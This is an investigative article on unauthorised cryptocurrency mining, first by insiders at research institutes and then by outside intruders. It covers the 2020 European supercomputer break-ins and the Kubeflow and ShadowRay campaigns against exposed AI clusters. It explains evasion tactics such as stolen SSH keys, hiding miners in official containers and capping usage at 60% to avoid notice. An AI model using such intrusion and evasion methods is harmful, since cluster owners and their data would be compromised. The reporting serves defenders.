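In September 2024, South Korean government auditors criticised several public research institutes for losing track of expensive Nvidia GPUs of the kind AI researchers need, which they had recorded as consumables instead of assets. At the Korea Food Research Institute, a staff member had used such GPUs to run a mining server, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Precious' GPU, Poorly Managed at Research Institutes*.

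The auditors blamed a director. According to Coinlive, they believe he started in April 2022 and set up the server in a part of the public relations office that few people could enter during the pandemic. It ran until September 2023. He allegedly spent institute money on air conditioning and wiring for it, used an encrypted connection to get past a firewall that blocked cryptocurrency sites, and posed as a colleague to obtain another GPU.

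Like B. in Sarov, the director built his own machine from his employer's parts instead of mining on a shared cluster, so the work did not pass through a scheduler that might have recorded it. His mining lasted about 17 months, compared with little more than one month for Khoo's on CSIRO's shared machines.

### Insider or stolen account?

When mining is traced to a user's account, the user can say that somebody else did it. This happened at Clemson University in South Carolina, probably in 2017. Staff saw that several nodes of the university's Palmetto cluster were running at full capacity although nobody had any work on them, and they traced the load to Monero mining under one student's account. The student denied knowing about it, and the university concluded that a hacker had taken over the account, according to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

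Nitin Madhok, the systems architect who investigated, concluded from the university's records of website-name lookups that nobody had ever exchanged the coins for money, so he thought the student's denial credible. This evidence is weak because the student could have sold the coins from a phone or home computer without the university seeing it, and Monero payments are hard to trace. The student may well have been telling the truth, but Clemson's records could show only which account had done the mining.

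In the NSF case, staff at the first centre suspected an intruder but found that the account's owner was doing the mining. Sorting known cases into insiders and outsiders depends partly on what the account holders said and whether anyone checked it.

### How the owners found out, and how little the miners made

These owners discovered the mining through its side effects, not by tracing the money. They noticed a strange weekend connection, slow machines, and busy nodes that should have been idle. CryptoNewz's *S Korean Government Agency Director 'Ran Crypto Mining Server at Work'* reports that an inventory check at the Korean institute found GPUs missing. Mining would go unreported if owners didn't look for such signs or miners caused fewer of them, so the known insiders are probably the more careless ones.

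The miners risked their careers for small amounts of money. The NSF researcher made at most $10,000, Khoo made less than A$10,000, and the Harvard miner may have made only a few hundred dollars. Free electricity was part of the attraction. Chris Berg, a researcher at RMIT University, suggested that the weather bureau's employees might have simply wanted the bureau to pay for the power, rather than access to fast computers.

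An insider might also reason that the machines would otherwise stand idle. This was largely true in Sarov, and idle machines led to the discovery of the mining at Clemson, but the other clusters were in use. Khoo slowed down other people's research, and Cuff complained about the resources used at Harvard. The NSF researcher said that he was doing research, and later that he was running tests, rather than claiming that the machines were idle. His excuses were more plausible because researchers do both on supercomputers every day.

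### What were they charged with?

None of the miners was accused of stealing data, and most were authorised to log in. Prosecutors therefore needed a law against misusing computers that people are allowed to use, and not every country has such a law.

In the United States, investigators did not find a criminal charge that fitted. The NSF Office of Inspector General said in its closing memorandum that it had too little evidence of unauthorised access to justify a prosecution, even though no user of either centre had permission to mine. Its September 2014 report gave a different reason, that there was too little evidence of criminal intent. That left the agency with only administrative penalties, so the researcher lost access to public money but was never prosecuted.

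Australian prosecutors charged Khoo with two offences for what he did once he was inside the machines. Modifying data without authorisation to cause impairment carries up to ten years in prison, and modifying restricted data carries up to two, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Government employee charged with using government IT systems to mine for cryptocurrency* (2019). He pleaded guilty to the first charge. The magistrate, Erin Kennedy, accepted that the mining had caused no lasting damage, which the law did not require, but found that it had reduced the machines' performance and the agency's productivity. She called his conduct reckless given the complexity of the system. On 18 September 2020 she sentenced him to 15 months' imprisonment, which he could serve in the community, with 300 hours of unpaid work.

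Russia had no specific penalty for mining when the Sarov story broke. In comments his firm republished as YUST's *Bitcoin minings the Nuclear physics* (2018), the lawyer Igor Pastukhov suggested that the mining might count as causing property damage by abusing trust, which carries up to five years, or as harming critical information infrastructure, which carries up to six. The court convicted B. under a different article, which punishes people who break the rules for operating computer systems and thereby cause more than one million rubles in damage. Recertifying the network cost 14% more than that threshold, while the electricity used by a few idle servers would probably have cost much less than it. Rybkin was also convicted of spreading malicious software, which may explain why he alone went to prison.

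Russkevich and Malygin think this article is the right one for employees who mine on their employer's computers. They contrast it with illegal access, which is committed by someone with no right to use the system. Their example is a web developer who left a publishing house in Oryol in 2015, later gave himself a new administrator's account on its website, and added a script that mined Monero on visitors' computers. He earned 0.03225 Monero. His lawyers objected that nobody had proved the coins could be turned into money, but the appeal court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the value of cryptocurrencies was common knowledge.

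Punishment in these cases had little to do with the amount of computing taken. The NSF researcher did community service after using more than $152,000 worth, while Rybkin was sent to a penal colony for mining that cost less than $18,000. His sentence probably had more to do with the use of a modem in violation of Sarov's secrecy rules than with the mining.

Many universities would not involve the police. The University of Michigan, for example, treats mining on university machines as a breach of its rule against using them for personal gain, according to its *Cryptocurrency Mining* page. Clemson warned people who mined on Palmetto, temporarily blocked their accounts and gave them security advice. Such cases leave no court file, and even Harvard's permanent ban became public only because a student newspaper reported on an internal email.

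## Was mining the motive for the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers?

In May 2020, operators in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took about a dozen research supercomputers offline because intruders had entered them with stolen logins. None of these centres is known to have found mining software, and the University of Edinburgh denied that the break-in on its machine had anything to do with mining. Within a week of the shutdowns, news reports said that the intruders had come to mine Monero, and somebody did mine Monero on research machines that spring.

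The closures began on Monday 11 May, when Edinburgh shut users out of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, after intruders exploited its login nodes. The same day, bwHPC, a network of research clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, took five machines offline. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre followed on Thursday, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) at the weekend, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020), the news site of the security company ESET. Hawk in Stuttgart, one of the five machines in Baden-Württemberg, was very large, with a peak speed of about 26 petaflops, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020).

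The Cyber Post added clusters in Dresden and Freiburg, and a second-hand report of an intrusion in Barcelona. Patrick Beuth, a journalist at Der Spiegel, counted at least nine German supercomputers under attack, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. Beuth also reported on emails telling users that an account with full administrative rights had been stolen. Staff had detected seven attacks, the first on 9 January, so intruders had apparently been active for four months before the closures.

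### How the intruders moved between centres

Researchers usually connect to a cluster using a pair of key files instead of typing a password each time. They do this through SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. A researcher copies the public file to each machine she wants to reach and keeps the private file, which proves who she is. She can lock the private file with a passphrase, but this is optional, and the administrator of the remote machine cannot tell whether she has done so.

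James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) why this suited the intruders. SSH keeps a list of the computers a user has connected to, and often the username and key for each. Someone who takes full control of one cluster can therefore collect unlocked private keys and a list of the machines those keys open. Researchers tend to start on a small university cluster and move up to bigger ones, and the heaviest users have accounts on as many machines as they can get.

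Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users and 3,000 processor cores, compared with ARCHER's 120,000. On Tuesday 12 May, Bath's staff heard of a coordinated attack on British centres and found that one of the accounts involved had access to Balena. By Wednesday afternoon the system administrator believed that intruders had compromised the machine, and the team took it offline until 22 May. Davenport saw strong evidence that the attack had reached Germany before Britain, and thought it had probably entered Britain through ARCHER. The warning also passed from Germany to Britain: Jülich told the German office of the supercomputer maker Cray, which told Cray's British office, which told Edinburgh.

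The intruders spread using stolen keys, which are equally useful to a miner, a spy and someone who collects logins to sell. Any evidence of their motive therefore has to come from what they did once inside, not from how they spread.

### Two incidents in one notice

The mining explanation comes almost entirely from a notice published on Friday 15 May by the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* quotes the team as describing two incidents "that may or may not be correlated".

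Incident One involved cryptocurrency mining. According to a summary by CloudSEK, a security company, some of the hijacked machines ran a hidden Monero miner. Others relayed the miners' traffic, often through further relays, to the server that distributed the mining work. A few relayed traffic of any kind, and the intruders often reached these through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The rest served as tunnels into private networks that can't be reached directly from the internet. In one case the miner ran only at night, most likely to avoid detection.

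This arrangement suits clusters, because compute nodes often have no internet connection of their own, and a relay at another university looks less suspicious in a network log than a mining pool does. The general-purpose relays could also have hidden the source of other attacks, so the group may have done more than mine. Still, someone hid a miner, scheduled when it ran and built a private route for its results, and that much effort suggests they wanted the coins. The timing also fits, since less than six months earlier Monero had switched to an algorithm designed for ordinary processors.

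In Incident Two the intruders left two small programs. One gave them full control of a machine and the other removed their traces from its log files. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) found that the first program simply opened a command line with full administrative rights. Security researchers called this program a loader, which suggests that it fetches something else, such as a miner. The intruders could have used the command line for anything, including mining, but the program does not show what they planned.

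The notice said that a "malicious group is currently targeting academic data centers for CPU mining purposes", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). This describes Incident One well. Infosecurity Magazine and The Cyber Post reported mining as the purpose of both incidents, so EGI's team may at first have given the same purpose for each. If it did, EGI was more careful by 20 May, when it wrote that mining malware had affected the targeted facilities only "in some instances" (EGI, 2020). EGI also had no evidence of intrusions at the data centres in its own federation, so the miners were probably on other organisations' machines. The owners of those machines have stayed anonymous.

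Eight months later, in ESET's *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, M.Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021) treated the two incidents as separate campaigns. They drew on information from the security team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which had helped research centres respond. They wrote that Incident One "appears to have focused on cryptocurrency mining". Incident Two was the most widespread of the attacks they knew of, "yet no payload was identified", meaning that nobody had found a program that carried out the intruders' purpose. They also described an earlier campaign that used a hidden backdoor called Kobalos, and its purpose is unknown too. EGI's reference numbers for the incidents look like dates. If they are, EGI opened its file on the mining on 21 April and its file on the log cleaner on 12 May, the day after ARCHER closed.

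### Which incident closed the supercomputers?

The machines that went offline in May seem to belong mostly to the incident with the log cleaner, in which nobody found a miner.

The British evidence is the most specific. On 13 May an anonymous administrator of a British supercomputer wrote on the discussion site Slashdot that intruders were using unlocked keys to move between systems and had taken full control of ARCHER. The administrator also gave the two internet addresses the intruders were coming from. Both addresses appeared in EGI's notice two days later, and Cado links them to Incident Two.

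The same evening, Bath's team received a warning from another British centre about two hidden files, one for gaining full control and one probably for altering logs. The warning included a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. The second file's hash matches one of the eight that Cado lists for Incident Two.

The physicist Robert Helling analysed the same pair of programs after intruders left them on a cluster at the physics faculty of Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. Cado adds that people in Germany, Britain, Spain and Switzerland had uploaded copies to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. The closures were all in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, and the unconfirmed report came from Barcelona.

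This mostly resolves the apparent contradiction between EGI and Edinburgh. EGI's team could be right that a group was mining Monero on academic machines even if Edinburgh is also right that nobody had done so on ARCHER.

News reports combined the two incidents into one story. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, repeated a claim that the attackers used a known flaw in Linux to gain full control and then installed a Monero miner. The administrator on Slashdot had mentioned that flaw only as a possibility and had not mentioned mining. Davenport's team never learned how the intruders gained full control, and he suspects a flaw that nobody knew about at the time. The reported sequence therefore seems to combine a guess about the attacks on British machines with miners from a different incident.

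CryptoSlate pointed out at the time that none of the centres' announcements had confirmed that mining malware was installed. ZDNet also noted that the centres had published no details of the intrusions, although its headline said that hackers had broken in to mine cryptocurrency. Davenport's timeline records that the headline appeared on the evening of Saturday 16 May, four days into Bath's investigation.

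### Cado's case for a single group

If the same group carried out both attacks, the mining in the first makes it more likely that mining was also the motive for the second. Cado made this argument on 16 May, the day after EGI's notice, calling the attacks "likely linked" and citing three pieces of evidence.

The simplest overlap between the two incidents is that intruders logged in to their victims from the same computer at a university in Kraków, which somebody had already broken into. A shared machine is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared country or network would be, although two separate groups can end up on the same poorly protected computer, especially if its passwords are in circulation.

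The miners in Incident One sent their results to a pool server that was not open to the public, so Cado thought the attackers probably ran it themselves. A private pool suggests that the attackers were well organised, but its use in one incident isn't enough to link that incident to another.

Cado made the link through the pool server's certificate, a file that identifies a server when it sets up an encrypted connection. Most public websites get their certificates from a recognised authority, but the pool server's owner had made this one. Cado found that eight other servers had used it at some point. One was on the China Science and Technology Network, an academic network from which intruders had logged in to victims' systems. Another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at an American university, which Cado contacted in case it was also a victim.

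Two unrelated people are very unlikely to make the same certificate, but they can share one if they both install a program that comes with it. Only nine servers in the world presented this certificate, so a popular program is an unlikely explanation, though an obscure one is possible. It is therefore quite likely that one person set up both the pool server and the machine on the Chinese network, or that whoever set up one copied the configuration of the other.

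The remaining step is less certain. Cado links the machine with the certificate to both incidents, but its address was not one of the two that the British administrator had published. One of those two was on the same Chinese national academic network, but this is weak evidence of a connection because such a network has many users.

Cado also contradicts itself about the pool server. It first places the server in Incident One, but a few lines later it describes the same address as the server "mentioned in Incident Two". The later phrase is probably a slip, because miners use pool servers and only Incident One had any miners. If the server did belong to Incident Two, it would be direct evidence of mining in the attacks that closed the supercomputers. As part of Incident One, it only confirms what EGI had already found.

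Other evidence suggests two groups. The miners used "a totally different toolset", according to M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, and the campaigns also differed in sophistication. Cado itself noted that the intruders in Incident Two had compiled their programs afresh on each victim's machine, so no two victims had identical files. When cryptojackers attack servers, Cado would normally expect several victims to upload the same file.

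WeLiveSecurity suggested that the attacks might be related because they had similar targets and came within one week. But that week is when the centres closed, not when the intruders arrived, so it is poor evidence of a link. Somebody had attacked a German machine in January, and Balena was under attack from 3 May. The centres closed at about the same time at least partly because they were warning each other.

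M.Léveillé and Sanmillan had months longer to investigate than Cado, and had help from CERN and other response teams. They too found that some of the addresses used to launch the attacks overlapped, and thought this odd, but they could not tell whether the campaigns were connected or the overlap was "a surprising coincidence". A connection seems more likely than not, perhaps because two groups traded stolen logins or used the same hacked computers as stepping stones. But that is a much weaker claim than Cado's, and such a connection would not mean that the intruders on ARCHER were miners.

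### What the operators said

The University of Edinburgh denied the mining claim more definitely than any other victim commented on its own case. A spokesman said that media reports linking the ARCHER break-in to mining "are incorrect", and that the university had found no evidence of harm to research, client or personal data. The Block corrected its article on 21 May. The university had good advice, since it was working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the machine's manufacturer. It did not explain how it had ruled out mining, and it offered no other motive. It probably did not deny mining out of embarrassment, since mining would have been less alarming than spying.

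LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, was more cautious. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), he said the centre could neither rule out nor confirm theories that the hackers wanted coronavirus research or cryptocurrency. He called EGI's account of mining malware a hypothesis that was not yet proven. That was a fair description for LRZ's own systems, but it understates EGI's findings in Incident One, where the team listed machines running a hidden miner.

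Kranzlmüller also argued that his staff would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption immediately. This is good evidence against large-scale mining on idle nodes. It is weaker evidence for a busy machine, where a miner replaces research jobs that were already keeping the processors busy, so total power may hardly change. It is also weak evidence against small-scale mining. Based on the figures for the EPYC 7742 server processor, mining on ten two-processor nodes draws about 4.5 kilowatts, 1% of what mining on a thousand such nodes would draw. At November 2026 prices, those ten nodes would earn about $25 a day, and ten nodes at each of a dozen centres would earn about $300 a day, which might be enough for a patient thief.

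He argued that his staff would also have noticed anyone transferring large amounts of data out at once without arranging it with the scientists concerned. If his monitoring argument counts against mining at LRZ, it counts about as much against bulk theft of research data. It doesn't rule out the theft of a few small files, such as keys and passwords, which are the only things the intruders are known to have stolen.

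Davenport also doubted the mining story, writing in June 2026 that he and others were "unconvinced" by it and that mining "might well be camouflage". An intruder with another aim could install a miner so that the owner would remove it, change the passwords and assume the break-in was ordinary crime. Davenport had seen the evidence at Bath, but he cites none for this idea.

The idea that the mining was camouflage fits some of the facts poorly. A decoy works only if the victim finds it, but the miners in Incident One were hidden, and one ran only at night. At ARCHER there was apparently no decoy, since Edinburgh ruled out mining. The idea is more plausible for the wave as a whole. If one group ran both campaigns, its miners on a few machines led the press to blame mining for the break-ins on all the others, whether or not the group intended this.

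Davenport's notes from the time suggest a simpler possibility, that the intruders at Bath were discovered before they carried out whatever they had planned. On 19 May 2020 he told the university's leadership that there was evidence of "preparatory work by the hackers", but no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything. Balena was under attack for no more than 12 days and was offline for part of that time.

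That explanation fits the German attacks less well, because the first dates from January. A miner loses income every day he controls a machine without mining on it, so he has little reason to spend months preparing. A spy or a collector of logins has more reason to wait. The January attack would be strong evidence against mining if it was part of Incident Two, but it may have belonged to another campaign.

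The lack of a payload also counts somewhat more against mining than against spying. Mining software earns money only while it runs, so investigators who examine a machine soon after a break-in have a fair chance of finding it running. An intruder who copied files a month earlier leaves only log entries, and these intruders had a tool for deleting those. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan add that most of the victims were poorly prepared to reconstruct what had happened. Mining remains a possible motive in Incident Two, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for stealing logins.

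### Were the intruders after COVID-19 research?

Spying was the other popular explanation. Several of the supercomputers were running coronavirus research, and in the same week the FBI warned that Chinese hackers were targeting such work. The administrator on Slashdot commented under a report of that warning and strongly hinted at China because both addresses he had seen were Chinese. Paganini, on the website Security Affairs, described both the espionage and mining theories as speculation.

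The addresses are weak evidence of the attackers' origin. They belonged to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the China Science and Technology Network. EGI's team listed both as compromised, along with the university in Kraków. An intruder who connects through a series of hacked networks appears to come from the last one. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence for a Chinese origin and that LRZ would hold back on such suspicions.

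He had three objections to the idea that the hackers wanted coronavirus research. LRZ had no major projects on the virus at the start of the year, when staff observed the first hacks. The algorithms and data are so specialised that outsiders would struggle to use them. And scientists publish such results anyway.

The dates are the strongest of these objections, since hardly anyone outside China was working on the virus on 9 January. But the intruders could have broken in for one purpose and found another later. Specialised data would be of little use to a casual thief, but a rival laboratory working for a government would know how to use it. Results can be published months after they are obtained, and a few months mattered a great deal in the spring of 2020.

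All three objections concern coronavirus research. They don't rule out other kinds of espionage, because supercomputers hold plenty of other work, including some for industry. At Bath, Davenport's own policy banned sensitive data from Balena, which would have made it a poor target for a spy but still useful for reaching larger machines.

Cado preferred the mining theory because EGI had reported finding mining malware. "If true", it wrote, the attackers were more likely to be criminals after money than spies. This was reasonable on 16 May, but it depended on the same people being behind both incidents.

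### What investigators have made public since

Bavaria's cybercrime prosecutors and its State Office of Criminal Investigation were working on the case by June 2020, with help from five LRZ staff. A later written question to the Bavarian government, published by the state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag), concerned who was behind the intrusions at LRZ and other European centres, and also covered the theft of unpublished research from Bavarian institutions. No charges, named suspects or official finding on the motive appear to have become public.

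Davenport wrote in June 2026, six years after the attacks, that people without access to classified information still don't know what the hack was. British intelligence or the Bavarian police may know more than they have published. Their silence could mean that a state was responsible, that the crime remains unsolved, or that nobody finished writing up an old case.

The table lists the main centres, with the machines in Incident One in the last row.

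| Centre | What it reported finding | What the operator said of the motive |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | Intruders exploited the login nodes | Reports of mining were "incorrect"; no other motive given |
| LRZ, near Munich | Intruders used hijacked accounts and manipulated systems | Mining unproven; theft of coronavirus research hard to imagine |
| Balena, Bath | Unauthorised access from other centres and signs of preparation | Davenport was unconvinced by mining, which might be camouflage |
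| CSCS, Switzerland | Malicious activity and illegal access | Background unclear, according to SecurityWeek |
| Jülich | An "IT security incident" on three systems | No motive given in its announcement |
| bwHPC, Baden-Württemberg | A "security incident" affecting five clusters, including Hawk | No motive given in its announcement |
| Taurus, Dresden | A "security issue" | No motive given in its announcement |
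| Unnamed academic centres in Incident One | Hidden Monero miners, relays and tunnels, reported by EGI's team | No statement from the operators; EGI's team said mining |

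## How do outsiders mine on cloud GPU and AI clusters?

Outsiders have often been able to mine on AI clusters because the owners left a control panel or job-submission service open to the internet, and it ran whatever anyone sent. These outsiders needed no key, unlike the intruders who spread through Europe's research centres in 2020 using researchers' keys. Others have used stolen cloud keys, or opened cloud accounts under false pretences and never paid the bill.

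### The usual course of an intrusion

People who look for open control panels usually run programs that try huge numbers of internet addresses and note which ones respond. A miner can therefore find a cluster without ever having heard of its owner.

A thief with a stolen cloud key doesn't even have to find an existing cluster, because the key lets a program send commands to a cloud account, including commands to start new machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, reported a campaign in which attackers used stolen logins with almost full administrative rights. According to *Stop AWS Cryptojacking*, they had miners running within ten minutes of getting in, and they used the same services that ordinary customers use to start machines and expand capacity.

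Once inside a cluster, the intruder submits the mining program to the scheduler as a job, and so doesn't have to break into the compute nodes separately. If the owner never set up logins, the job records won't show who submitted it. The mining continues until someone notices slow jobs, a large bill or a connection to a mining pool.

### Kubeflow in 2020 and 2021

Microsoft described this pattern on machine-learning clusters as early as 2020. The attackers got in through Kubeflow, a free toolkit for running machine-learning work on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a program that starts software on a cluster's machines and keeps it running. The software comes in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs.

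Kubeflow users manage their work from a browser dashboard. By default, people outside the cluster's network can reach it only through a tunnel. Some owners, apparently for convenience, put the dashboard on the internet, where anyone who found it could start containers.

Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) reports that in April 2020 the company's cloud security staff noticed the same suspicious container on tens of clusters. It ran XMRig, a free program for mining Monero that was used in most of the cases below. Most of the clusters used Kubeflow, so the staff inferred that the attackers had got in through it. Machine-learning nodes suited the attackers because they are often powerful and sometimes include GPUs.

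A second campaign followed in late May 2021. Weizman (2021) reported in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* that new containers appeared on many clusters at the same moment, so the attackers had probably compiled a list of open dashboards beforehand. They checked which CPUs and GPUs each cluster had, then started at least two miners on it. XMRig ran on the CPUs and Ethminer on the GPUs, which could still mine Ethereum at the time.

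The 2021 attackers were also harder to spot because they ran their miners inside official containers of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. A year earlier, Microsoft had advised cluster owners to allow only containers from trusted sources, but that rule would probably have allowed these containers too.

### Is Ray's missing login check a flaw?

In the largest known campaigns of this kind, attackers got in through Ray, a free framework that spreads AI work written in Python over many machines. Anyscale develops Ray and has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. People send jobs to a Ray cluster through a dashboard and its job-submission service. Until November 2025, the free version didn't check who was sending them.

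In 2023, security researchers from several groups reported five flaws in Ray, each of which received a CVE number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale fixed four of them but left the fifth, a missing login check (CVE-2023-48022). In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run the code people send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run code without exploiting a flaw. The cluster's owner therefore has to keep strangers off the network around it. Anyscale also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect to protect the network, although it promised to add one eventually.

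The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks the flaw as "Disputed" and records Anyscale's position that Ray is only meant for a strictly controlled network. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, argued in March 2024 that this label was itself harmful. Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and Google's database of flaws in open-source software didn't list this one at the time. A company could get a clean scan and still have a cluster that accepted jobs from anyone.

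Oligo also disagreed that careless owners were at fault. It pointed out that guides for running Ray on Kubernetes, including an official one, encouraged people to make the dashboard reachable from every network the machine was connected to. The industry experts it consulted had never heard of the job-submission service or the CVE.

Anyscale's argument is sound by definition, since running code isn't a flaw in a service built to do so. But it depends on owners reading the security documentation, and the people who set up Ray clusters are mostly AI specialists in a hurry. What happened next suggests that many of them hadn't read it.

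### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo named the flaw ShadowRay, and the name soon came to mean the attacks as well. The oldest trace Oligo found was a remote-control session opened on a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023, more than two months before the CVE became public. The first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma.

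By March 2024 Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most already had miners or remote-control sessions on them, and similarities between the clusters suggested that the same attackers had compromised many of them. Some copies of the XMRig miner ran only in memory, and others mined Zephyr, a small cryptocurrency. Attackers also used a miner called NBMiner.

Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been affected were worth almost a billion dollars. It based this on the price of renting such hardware, which at AWS could reach $858,480 a year for one machine, so the total is about a year's rent for nearly 1,200 of the most expensive machines. The estimate doesn't measure what the attackers earned. The only direct evidence of their success is that one of them ranked 148th out of 3,216 miners in a Zephyr pool. That is a modest rank for someone with hundreds of GPU clusters,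 but the attackers used several pools and coins and may have earned more elsewhere.

Oligo found that, besides processors, the intruders could reach passwords for production databases, private login keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Tokens for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, would have let them replace a company's published models with altered ones. Many clusters ran with full administrative rights, and some held models that were serving customers at the time.

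For most of this data, the evidence shows only that the attackers could have taken it. The clearest evidence of actual theft is in the clusters' job histories, which show that the attackers copied out password hashes. These are scrambled versions of the machines' passwords, and an attacker with enough time can work out the weak ones.

Oligo called ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure. That may be right if Ray's missing login check counts as a vulnerability. But Anyscale considers it only a matter of bad configuration, and if so, the Kubeflow attackers had done much the same thing nearly four years earlier.

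### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers found new attackers using the same way in. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) traced the campaign to a group or person using the name IronErn440, who may have been active since September 2024.

The attackers first sent a tiny test job to Ray dashboards all over the internet. Any cluster that ran it contacted a server the attackers were watching, which revealed the cluster's address. The attackers then submitted real jobs. When one failed, they read the error message in Ray's job history, corrected the program and tried again. The researchers later used the same open history to trace much of the attackers' activity.

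The attackers spread through a cluster using Ray's normal functions. Their program got a list of working nodes from Ray and submitted a job to each one. They also used captured clusters to search for new targets, so the campaign behaved partly like a worm. Lumelsky and Elbaz think an AI model wrote much of the code, because it was full of tidy explanatory comments that an attacker has little reason to write.

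The attackers stored their programs on GitLab, a website where developers share code, and the machines they had taken over checked it for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

One of the attackers' programs counted a cluster's processors and GPUs, then requested 60% of them from Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe this was meant to leave enough capacity for the owner's work to continue, so that nobody would investigate. On the largest cluster they describe, which had more than a thousand active nodes, the miners used 100% of the processors on 60% of the machines. The cluster's average use would have looked high but unremarkable, even though each affected machine was at full load. Several other clusters showed 99%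 processor use, so the attackers evidently didn't apply the 60% limit everywhere.

The attackers favoured clusters with A100s, the Nvidia data-centre GPUs that preceded the H100. On one such machine, programs were occupying 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs at 0% use. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a miner was running in a separate process that the dashboard missed. This is plausible, but a GPU holding an AI model that nobody was using could look the same.

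The evidence of GPU mining is stronger for the later part of the campaign. After moving to GitHub, the attackers added Rigel, a GPU miner, and a payment address for the cryptocurrency Zano. The main mining program sent its results to a Monero pool. Pearl, the coin that later made stolen GPUs much more profitable, didn't launch until the following April, so the clusters' CPUs may have been worth as much to the attackers as the A100s.

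Several groups were using the same clusters and fighting over them. The attackers' scripts searched for other people's mining programs, shut them down, and blocked the machine from contacting the mining pools that rivals used. One script also shut down any process that took more than 25% of a processor, except the attackers' own miner. Ordinary AI work easily exceeds that limit, and Lumelsky and Elbaz found that legitimate jobs were often shut down along with the rival miners. Shutting down the owner's jobs risks alerting administrators, so the attackers seem to have worried more about competitors than about being discovered.

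The attackers also installed a tool for overloading websites and aimed it at a type of connection that mining pools commonly use. They may have been targeting rival pools or selling such attacks as a second business.

Their income is unknown. They reached first place at one new pool, but it had only a little over a hundred registered miners. Renting the large cluster would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, probably far more than mining on it could earn.

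### What the miners could read and what they took

Someone who can run jobs on a Ray cluster can usually read what the other jobs are working with. In the second campaign this included customers' requests, program code and the models themselves. One server was connected to shared storage with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, several years of a company's work. (Lumelsky and Elbaz add that it would unpack to petabytes, which can hardly be right, since it would require compression of more than 4,000 to 1.)

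They report that the attackers took database passwords, at least one of which gave full control of a database behind a working product. They say only that the attackers could have stolen models. Wiz, another security company, lists models and datasets among what the attackers stole, but its short summary of the ShadowRay campaign gives no evidence for this.

| | ShadowRay | ShadowRay 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
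| Oldest trace | 5 September 2023 | Possibly September 2024 |
| Made public | March 2024 | 18 November 2025 |
| Known victims | Hundreds of clusters | No total; one cluster had more than 1,000 nodes |
| Coins mined | Zephyr and others | Monero, later Zano as well |
| Data taken | Password hashes | Database passwords |
| Data within reach | Databases, access tokens, models in use | Source code, models, datasets, customers' requests |

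### How many clusters did they take over?

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, a figure that news reports about the second campaign often repeated. Elsewhere in their article they put the number at more than 200,000. They confirmed only that "a portion" of these servers were vulnerable or already compromised. Some are decoys that security researchers leave open to record attacks. Nobody has published a count of the real victims.

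The growth in exposed servers is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that only a few thousand were exposed at the time of the first campaign, but they also describe a tenfold rise, which would put the earlier number at 20,000 or more. In *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), the internet-scanning company Censys reported finding only 315 affected hosts in March 2024.

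Part of the gap may come from what each company counted. A Ray cluster normally has one dashboard however many machines it contains, so 315 dashboards could belong to thousands of servers. That number also fits reasonably well with Oligo's hundreds of compromised clusters. It doesn't fit with the later figure of 230,000, which would be a more than 700-fold increase in 20 months. Ray became more popular, but decoys and a different search method probably explain much of that rise.

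### Ray gets a login

Anyscale responded to the first campaign by publishing a tool that checks whether a cluster's connections are open to the outside. It said the affected clusters were misconfigured and that the clusters it hosts for paying customers already required a login.

Ray got a login for everyone else two years after Anyscale had promised it. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, three days after the report on ShadowRay 2.0. All parts of a cluster share a secret token, and Ray rejects any request that lacks it. Saglam wrote that the check would be on by default, but owners had to switch it on in version 2.52.0, released five days after the announcement.

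VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, promptly filed a new CVE for this insecure default. The CVE catalogue's administrators had withdrawn it by 2 December because it wasn't a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model and overlapped with the disputed entry, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The disputed entry is still in the catalogue with both positions attached.

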